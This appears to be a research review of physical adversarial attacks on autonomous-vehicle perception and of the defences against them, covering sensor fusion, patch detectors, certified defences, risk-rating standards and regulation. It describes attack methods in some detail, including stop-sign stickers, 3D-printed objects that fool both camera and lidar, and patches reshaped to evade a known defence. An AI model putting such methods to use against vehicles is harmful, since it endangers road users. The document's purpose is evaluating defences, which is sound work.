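If each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and the failures are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. An attacker tries to raise the chance that the lidar misses an obstacle the other sensor has missed. If one object fools both sensors, that chance is close to 1 and the lidar adds almost no protection.

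### What a second sensor can catch

Most attacks affect only one sensor, because each sensor measures something different. A camera records colour and brightness. Lidar fires laser pulses and uses their reflections to measure distance, so it records shape. Radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures speed and works in fog and rain, but it gives a coarser picture. An adversarial T-shirt changes the colours a camera records but hardly changes the wearer's shape, so the lidar still records a person-shaped cluster of points. A laser that adds a fake vehicle to a lidar scan doesn't add a matching vehicle to the camera's picture.

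This protection works best for obstacles. Lidar can detect the board of a stop sign but captures its printed surface poorly, so it offers little help when stickers change what the sign appears to say.

A second sensor also helps only if the safety system uses it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), using OpenPilot, driver assistance software that works with more than 300 car models. In simulation, a car running OpenPilot approached a slower vehicle at 50 mph. The team added errors of 10 to 38 metres to the software's distance estimates, in line with those adversarial patches had caused in earlier studies. Without safeguards, all 120 runs ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 without an attack. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but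 only 19% of them when it relied on the same false distances.

Attacks on steering were harder to contain. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented 41% of accidents from these attacks, because it sometimes stopped the car behind the vehicle ahead before the car left its lane. Adding a simulated driver and a limit on extreme commands raised this to 53%. Against combined attacks on distance and steering, the simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the full set of safeguards prevented only 52%. The emergency brake had priority and overrode the driver, even when steering would have worked better.

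These results support the sceptical view for attacks on distance estimates, at least in cars whose emergency brakes have an independent sensor. But some cars' emergency brakes use the same camera data as the driver assistance system, and some cars switch emergency braking off while that system is active. The team injected the errors directly instead of showing the software a patch, so the study measures how well the safeguards contain a successful attack, not how often an attack succeeds.

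### An object that camera and lidar both miss

The best evidence against relying on two sensors is *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), in which Cao, Wang and colleagues changed an object's shape instead of its colours, since shape affects both sensors. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. A program repeatedly moved the points that define its surface and calculated how the object would look to the camera and the lidar, until both failed to detect it. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken.

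In one study, researchers attacked the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, testing three types of object in 100 recorded road scenes each. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. An object designed for one fusion method also worked on another about 75% of the time, so these attacks transferred much better than the stop sign attacks did to commercial cars.

The team then 3D-printed the objects. A lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect one of the objects in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with a camera and a lidar, neither sensor detected the object at 85% to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

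This shows that two sensors can share a weakness, but the demonstration has limits. The attack was white-box, and the test of both sensors together used a miniature scene, not a moving car. The attack also didn't target radar, so an emergency brake with its own radar might still stop the car, although a plastic object may return only a weak echo. Cao and colleagues argue that this backup is imperfect, citing a study in which emergency brakes in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. They add that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

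### The rules for combining sensors

In late fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the software matches the lists. If the car accepts any object that either sensor reports, a hiding attack must fool both sensors, but an appearing attack needs to fool only one. If the car accepts only objects that both sensors report, the reverse is true. A designer can weigh the sensors differently for different objects, but making one kind of attack harder tends to make the other easier. In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' data before looking for objects, so it has no separate lists to compare.

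Researchers have tested few of these designs against attacks. In their April 2026 review, Khan and colleagues found that only 7 of 48 papers attacked systems with sensor fusion, and some of those attacks interfered with just one sensor. Sixteen papers recommended fusion as a defence, but according to the review, none showed that it would stop the attack in question. Adding radar is not a complete defence either, because the review also describes a 2024 attack in which physical objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once.

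The review's own demonstration is less convincing. Khan and colleagues pasted a pedestrian into recorded camera pictures and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The software reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. But the review lists the model they used, PointPillars, as working from lidar data alone. If they used the standard version, the experiment shows only that false lidar points can fool a lidar detector, which was already known. A real attacker would also have to synchronise the false camera and lidar signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.

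*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that fusion can fail. The study tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, each of which uses one trained model to turn sensor data into driving commands, without separate modules for detection and planning. The team attacked the cameras and left the other sensors working normally. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

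When Sahu and colleagues blurred every camera frame, an effect that sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser can produce, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. The sensors that still worked did not make up for the loss of the cameras. Blurring about two frames a second reduced Transfuser's score to 36 and Interfuser's to 70. Interfuser usually did better under attack, which the researchers attribute to a separate safety controller that limits its actions.

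The results for electromagnetic interference were less consistent. In some attacked drives, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100, compared with 74 without an attack. The study used one simulated 1,130-metre route and gives one score per setting, so small differences mean little, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Maps and checks over time

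A map is most useful against attacks on signs, which lidar is least able to counter. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even when stickers have hidden the sign from its camera. A map can also expose a fake speed limit sign on a road with a known limit.

However, roadworks and temporary signs make any map out of date. A car that always relied on its map would ignore a new stop sign, while one that always relied on its camera would stop for fake ones. Following whichever source is more cautious prevents most dangerous errors, but lets an attacker cause unnecessary stops. A map also can't show pedestrians or other vehicles, and it is useful only if the car can locate itself. Khan and colleagues reviewed one attack that used false satellite signals to target a car's estimate of its position, which combined data from several sensors.

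A car can also check whether its sensor data are consistent over time. AD², a detector built by Sahu and colleagues, compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, both with each other and with the previous set. It then labels the latest images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur, electromagnetic interference or digitally added ghost objects.

AD² made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route it had not seen in training, and it took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for driving. But the team trained and tested the detector on the same three attacks, so the perfect score doesn't show whether it would detect unfamiliar ones. It might miss them, because methods that had learned only what normal pictures look like detected the blur but couldn't reliably tell the other two attacks from normal driving.

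The test also can't rule out frequent false alarms. The detector raised none on 1,780 normal samples, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. The actual rate may be far lower, but it would take much more driving to show this.

A printed patch is a harder test for this kind of check because it is a real object that looks much the same in overlapping cameras and moves naturally from frame to frame. Sahu and colleagues did not test printed patches or an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that evading the detector would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. That is plausible for attacks that use such signals, but it doesn't apply to printed patches. They also did not connect the detector to the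 car's controls, so the study doesn't show that an alarm would prevent a crash.

### Training on attacked images

Safeguards such as a second sensor leave the vision model as it is. Adversarial training tries to correct the model itself by including attacked pictures in its training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

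For each picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, the inner step finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that causes the greatest error $L$. The outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. This should teach the model to resist small changes of the kind used in training, but the formula doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training on the model that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The strongest attack caused an average error of 34.5 metres when that vehicle was within 20 metres. Training the model on a mixture of attacks reduced the average error to 5.8 metres, which could still cause a collision at such close range.

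The team also retrained YOLOv8, a recent version of the YOLO detector, to find stop signs. The table gives its average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses signs or reports false ones. The Auto-PGD attack changes the picture in many small steps.

| Training | Random noise | Fast sign method | Auto-PGD | Sticker method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 70.5% | 72.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
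| Sticker method only | 55.1% | 40.8% | 88.1% | not given |
| Mixture of all four | 90.6% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.0% |

Training on the sticker method alone made the detector worse against the other three attacks. Training on the mixture raised the two lowest scores but lowered the two highest. The mixture looks better if missed signs matter most, because with it the detector found a larger share of the real signs under all four attacks.

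Adversarial training adds no delay while the car is driving, but it can reduce accuracy in some situations. When the vehicle ahead was 60 to 80 metres away, random noise made the retrained distance model place it 43 metres too close on average. Before retraining, the same noise caused an error of 0.14 metres. Chen, Wang and colleagues see this as a trade-off of focusing the model on nearby vehicles. But the other three attacks caused errors of less than 2 metres at that range, so the 43-metre error may be an isolated failure.

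Another defence cleans each picture before the model processes it. An image generator that removed the attack cut the 34.5-metre error to 5.0 metres, but took one to two seconds per picture, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres. Simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds but were less reliable.

All these tests used digitally altered pictures that the team had prepared in advance, so they don't show how a retrained model would perform against a printed pattern, or against a new pattern that an attacker computes for that model.

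### Finding the patch while driving

A run-time defence looks for a patch in each picture and usually covers it before the detector looks for objects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such defences on pictures of people, using 94 types of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.7%. The table shows five of the nine.

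| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average precision | Time per picture | Against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Looks for areas unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5% | 0.07 s | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 32 s | Largely unaffected |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 0.04 s | Easily bypassed |
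| Jedi | Looks for unusually dense, irregular detail | 58.9% | 3.4 s | Fairly robust |
| DIFFender | Uses an image generator with random steps | 56.2% | 12 s | Fairly robust |

None of the five defences is accurate, fast and robust against an informed attacker. NutNet is the closest to practical, since a car at 30 mph travels only about a metre while NutNet processes an image. PAD is almost as accurate and much more robust against an informed attacker, but the car would travel more than 400 metres before PAD finished.

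To attack a defended target, Zheng and colleagues included the defence in the calculation of the patch. For example, they could bypass a defence that detects abrupt changes between pixels by making the patch smoother. Jedi is harder to evade because it detects dense detail, and removing that detail makes a patch less effective.

NutNet raised average precision from 34% to 72% against one of the conventional patches, but only from 73% to 81% against one that looked like an ordinary picture. The second gain was smaller partly because the natural-looking patch did much less damage even without the defence. An attacker therefore gives up some strength to make a patch harder to find.

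The team also photographed printed patches from up to 9 metres away. Most defences that did well on altered image files also did well on these photographs, which supports the sceptical view. PAD was an exception because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. In a car, PAD could hide a pedestrian from the detector even when there was no attack.

### Guarantees for patches up to a given size

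Certified defences try to end the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no patch of a given size can succeed, whatever is printed on it. One way is to cover part of the picture. Let $x$ be a clean picture, $x'$ the same picture with a patch, and $m$ a mask that blanks out the whole area of the patch. The two masked pictures are then identical, so the detector $f$ must give the same answer for both:

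$$m\odot x'=m\odot x\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(m\odot x')=f(m\odot x)$$

The patch could be anywhere in the picture, so the defence has to try many masks. ObjectSeeker, for example, draws lines across the picture and runs the detector on the part to each side of every line. If the patch is small, at least some of those parts won't contain it. If the detector can recognise the object from one of these patch-free parts, the attacker can't hide the object, even with full knowledge of the defence.

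Another certified defence, DetectorGuard, makes a second, more robust check for objects and raises an alarm if the main detector has missed one. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it reduces performance on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. But its guarantee covers only objects for which the proof succeeds, and an alarm doesn't determine how the car should respond.

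In a test by Zheng and colleagues with one patch and one detector, ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32% to 69%, while the uncertified NutNet reached 87%. A certified defence can therefore do worse against known attacks in exchange for protection against unknown ones. ObjectSeeker also must run the detector many times on each image, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches it must allow for.

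The size limit is also a problem for cars, because a patch takes up more of the picture as the car approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 10 metres and 100 pixels at 5 metres. A guarantee for patches up to 50 pixels wide would therefore stop applying once the car was closer than 10 metres. A poster that covers an entire stop sign defeats the method at any distance, because any mask that hides the poster also hides the sign. The guarantee also doesn't apply to blur or interference that affects the whole picture.

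### What an update can fix

Once a manufacturer learns of a pattern that fools its model, it can retrain the model and send the new version to its cars. Retraining may fix the underlying weakness or only block that one pattern, depending on how well the training carries over to other patterns.

Zheng and colleagues retrained three run-time defences on a wide range of patches, then tested them on two types they had left out. Against one of these types, average precision rose from 4% to 71% for SAC but only from 18% to 22% for Adyolo. An update can therefore protect against patterns the manufacturer has never seen, but the benefit varies greatly between defences. The results for YOLOv8 suggest that an update based only on the pattern found on the road could make the model worse against others.

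Both studies tested their retrained models on attacks that already existed. A real attacker could buy an updated car and search for a new attack. Frequent updates would still help by forcing the attacker to repeat the work, as Raff and colleagues argue, but neither study measured how long a new search would take. If the updated detector failed, a car that stores signs or tracks objects over time would still have those safeguards.

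If a car already has radar, the manufacturer may be able to update the software so that the emergency brake no longer relies on the camera. The brake was far more effective with independent data in the OpenPilot simulations. This fix would work against any pattern that fools only the camera, including patterns nobody has predicted, but a car without a suitable second sensor would need new hardware.

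An update can also introduce a new fault in every car that receives it. The retrained OpenPilot model, for example, made large errors with distant vehicles, and a manufacturer that tested the update only against the original attack would miss them.

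## How likelihood and severity are combined into a risk rating

A manufacturer has to decide whether to pay for a second sensor or a retrained vision model, or spend the money on other faults. To decide, it must rate a harm that would be grave but may never happen. Two engineers who accept every experiment on stickers and commercial cars can still give the same attack opposite ratings, because they define risk differently or have different attackers in mind. These differences explain part of the dispute between the sceptical and critical-threat views, and more road tests wouldn't settle that part.

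### A score for how likely an attack is

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) present what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on such vehicles. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight kinds. They use "risk" to mean only the likelihood that someone will use a given kind of attack in real life. A laser attack, for example, can work well in experiments, but they think few attackers would choose it because the equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street.

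They score each kind of attack on several factors and multiply the scores:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(A)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(A\mid R_i)$$

Here $A$ is a kind of attack, $R_i$ is one factor, and $P(A\mid R_i)$ is a score for how strongly that factor favours using the attack. They name seven factors but have so far used three: deployability (how easily someone can set the attack up), stealthiness and cost. A high grade scores 1, a medium grade 2/3 and a low grade 1/3. Cost is scored in reverse, so a cheap attack scores 1.

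| Kind of attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Printed patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
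| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

A printed patch is cheap and easy to put up, but its odd pattern may attract attention, so it scores 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.67. A laser does badly on all three factors and scores 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.04.

The top-ranked attack is an ordinary picture, such as a poster of a person that a camera mistakes for a pedestrian. It needs no computed pattern, which fits the sceptics' argument that attackers would choose simpler methods. But computed patches rank second, and Chakraborty and Chen want developers and policymakers to concentrate on the top three attacks.

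The scores work better as a rough ranking than as exact measurements. Chakraborty and Chen concede that their grades are subjective and that real values would require a user study. Changing one grade can reorder the table. If 3D printing counted as a medium cost instead of a high one, the 3D object's score would double to 0.67, level with the patch and above the camouflage. The scores also can't be literal probabilities, because the printed picture's score of 1 would mean that an attacker was certain to use one.

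More seriously, the score ignores whether the attack works. Effectiveness is one of the seven factors, but Chakraborty and Chen leave it out for now, along with the attacker's knowledge, robustness to weather and light, and whether anyone has tested the attack on a whole vehicle. If effectiveness became a fourth factor and the patch got a low grade, as the failures on most commercial cars suggest it should, its score would fall to 0.67 × 1/3 = 0.22. A second low grade, for needing inside knowledge of the model, would lower the score to 0.07, the current score for electromagnetic interference. But the formula has no rule for choosing evidence, so someone who relied on success rates from research models could grade effectiveness as high and leave the score at 0.67.

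None of the seven factors measures severity either. A patch that hides a pedestrian and a patch that changes the speed limit shown on a dashboard get the same score if they are equally cheap, easy and discreet. In their policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), Chakraborty and Chen describe the risks of physical attacks as still unknown. Their ranking covers only the likelihood of an attack, so it leaves those risks unknown.

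### One stop sign, rated twice

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, rates severity and likelihood separately. In place of likelihood it uses attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out the attack, so motive plays no direct part. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the example table with which the standard combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5:

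| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An analyst rates an attack's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating has to follow ISO 26262, the standard on accidental faults in a car's electronics. The analyst also rates the attack's feasibility, for which ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on car cybersecurity, offers three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

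Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from a driverless car, which then hits another vehicle at the junction. Both sides can accept that the impact is severe. The points below come from the standard's example scale, but the levels chosen for each factor only illustrate how each side might reason.

| Factor | Sceptical assumptions | Critical-threat assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months to find a working pattern: 17 | Up to a week to reprint a known one: 1 |
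| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy, at the roadside: 1 | Easy, at the roadside: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 35 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

The time an attack takes affects the risk value most. If the only change were that the first attacker had a ready-made pattern, the total would fall from 35 to 19, making feasibility medium and raising the risk value to 4. Swapping any other single factor leaves the value at 2. If the second attacker needed six months, the risk value would fall from 5 to 3, and no other single swap would change it. The scale exaggerates the effect of time, because the points jump from 4 for up to a month's work to 17 for up to six months.

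The analyst therefore has to decide whether to rate the first attacker, who must find a pattern that works, or a follower who copies it. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, studied this problem for attacks on a car's electronics. In one example, the attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at a chip while it checks its software. That attack can get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on whether someone has published the method and how much access the attacker has. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. They also don't count secrecy as a protection unless there is evidence that an attacker couldn't recover the information from another unit of the same type.

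Their reasoning only partly carries over to stickers. Anyone can print a pattern shared as an image file, but the copy may fail on another car, or on the same car after an update. Car 2 in the four-car tests missed stop signs under two published attacks. Rating the follower makes most sense for a car like that, until its maker fixes the weakness.

Some researchers doubt that an attacker's effort can be measured on a single scale. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured an attack that corrupted the training data of a road-sign classifier. It took 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no sound way to add these together, so they reported each one, and the damage, separately. The attack wasn't physical, but sticker attacks raise the same difficulty, since there is no obvious way to compare a month of an expert's time with the price of a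 car to practise on.

The standard's other two methods are simpler, and they can settle the rating before anyone looks at the evidence. One uses only the attacker's route to the target: network access counts as high feasibility, adjacent as medium, local as low and physical as very low. The other borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to grade software flaws:

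$$E=8.22\cdot V\cdot C\cdot P\cdot U$$

$V$ is the attack's route, $C$ its complexity, $P$ the privileges it needs and $U$ whether a user has to act. As Breier and Hou show, a physical route sets $V$ at 0.20, which limits $E$ to at most 0.91. That always counts as very low, because the very low range goes up to 1.05. Under either method, an attack that needs physical access gets a risk value of at most 2, however well it works.

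A sticker on a road sign may not count as physical access, because the attacker never touches the car. An analyst could instead call the attack adjacent, since the attacker only has to get near the car's route. With the simpler of the two methods, feasibility would then be medium and the risk value 4. These categories suit computer connections better than road signs. The points method at least makes the assumptions visible.

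The standard also suggests that when several routes lead to the same harm, the easiest one should set the rating. Knocking over a stop sign takes less than a day, no expertise and ordinary tools, for a total of 1 point. If the car relies on seeing the sign, this route alone gives a risk value of 5. The argument that an attacker would simply knock the sign over is therefore a reason to think that stickers add little to the danger of a missed stop sign, but not that the danger is small.

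In Breier and Hou's terms, one route dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and demands no more of any of the five factors. A manufacturer should address the dominant route first, and for stop signs a good map would often address both routes. A pattern that hides a pedestrian has no such crude substitute, so it needs its own rating.

Stealth, which makes up a third of the factors in Chakraborty and Chen's score, isn't among the standard's five, and researchers disagree about whether it should be. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) takes another of the standard's example formulas, in which risk is 1 plus impact times feasibility, and inserts a factor for evading detection. By contrast, when Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in the face-recognition industry for *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility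 of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, respondents saw visible but easy attacks as more threatening than imperceptible ones. But many face-recognition gates have no guard to notice a visible attack, whereas a road sign has passers-by, so a conspicuous pattern on one may not stay up for long.

### What the rules require

The main international rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its current text took effect on 10 January 2025. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle. The manufacturer must then protect the vehicle with proportionate measures, watch for new attacks after the cars are sold, and keep the assessment up to date.

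What counts as proportionate depends on the manufacturer's own rating. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, and under the regulation it must focus on the risks that the manufacturer has rated as high. It is therefore more likely to test the protections against a sticker attack rated 5 than against the same attack rated 2. This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer the sceptical assumptions wherever they can defend them.

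It's unclear whether the regulation covers altered signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker changes only the sign. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider any relevant threat, including threats it doesn't list. A company whose production car had failed a published test would struggle to argue that the threat was irrelevant.

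Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should guard against where appropriate. But it doesn't apply directly to cars covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws, so Article 15 has little direct effect on an ordinary car's vision system until the Commission does so.

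In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, in two parallel versions. One is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Like No. 155, it belongs to a 1958 agreement that the United States, Canada and China haven't joined. Those three countries voted for the other version, which falls under a 1998 agreement. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is basing mandatory national standards on that version.

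The new rules don't cover driver assistance. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, says they require a manufacturer to show that its system "poses no unreasonable risk". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence must include virtual, track and road tests. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates' state news agency WAM, gave a date about a month after adoption.

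WAM also reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This requirement could matter more for sticker attacks than any cybersecurity rule. A competent driver can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that can't would seem to fall short, whether a vandal or a computer chose the pattern. The requirement's effect will depend on whether authorities include altered signs in their tests. The cybersecurity rules are also still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN task-force meeting in September 2026 whose agenda included the cyber requirements in the new regulation and changes to No. 155 for remotely operated vehicles.

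### Precaution and what it displaces

The case for precaution rests partly on the expected growth of robotaxi fleets. The AFP report cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China and the United States had a combined 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, and a forecast of 700,000 to 3 million worldwide by 2035. Many cars approved in 2027 could still be in use then, so a rating based on how rarely people attack today's small fleets could be badly out of date within the life of a single car. Supporters of precaution can also argue that a death is irreversible, while an unnecessary defence only wastes money.

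The reply is that wasting money can also lead to deaths. Ordinary crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, while there is no confirmed death from a physical adversarial attack. Engineers who spend a year on defences against adversarial patches can't spend that year helping cars detect pedestrians at night or in rain. A defence should therefore have to do more good than the best other use of the same money, which is a stricter test than having some benefit.

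Suppose harmful attacks happen $\lambda$ times a year, each does damage worth $H$, and a defence prevents a share $e$ of that damage over $T$ years. If the same money would otherwise prevent ordinary crash damage worth $B$, the defence is the better choice only if

$$\lambda\,T\,e\,H>B,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda>\frac{B}{T\,e\,H}.$$

Suppose each attack does $20 million of damage and the defence halves that damage for ten years. If the alternative would prevent $20 million of ordinary damage over the same period, the defence prevents more when there are more than 0.2 attacks a year. If the alternative would prevent $60 million, the threshold is 0.6. Five years without a reported attack is consistent with rates up to about 0.6 a year, so a sceptic and a supporter of precaution could each choose a rate that fits the record and supports their own conclusion.

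The formula also treats ten deaths in one attack as equal to ten deaths in separate crashes. Some people would give the attack more weight, because someone intended it or because a fault shared by a whole fleet could damage trust in every driverless car. Others would say a life saved counts the same whatever the cause. Experiments can't settle this question, and it accounts for much of the disagreement when one person calls the threat "critical", meaning grave, and another takes the word to mean likely.

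Breier and Hou's method lets people act without agreeing on how probable an attack is. They accept that testing every electronic component against every physical attack is uneconomic, but they don't think the need for physical access justifies ignoring all such attacks. Their method requires stronger evidence of resistance when the harm is severe and when success against one vehicle helps against others. A manufacturer gets no credit for assumed resistance until it has that evidence. For road signs, a manufacturer would have to show that its cars resist published patterns or accept the higher rating.

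Such a test need not take long, since the rooftop trials took only hours per car. The objection about lost opportunities is therefore weak against basic testing, but it is much stronger against a specialised patch detector, which does nothing about ordinary crashes. An emergency brake with its own sensor is easier to justify because it also works when the camera fails by accident.
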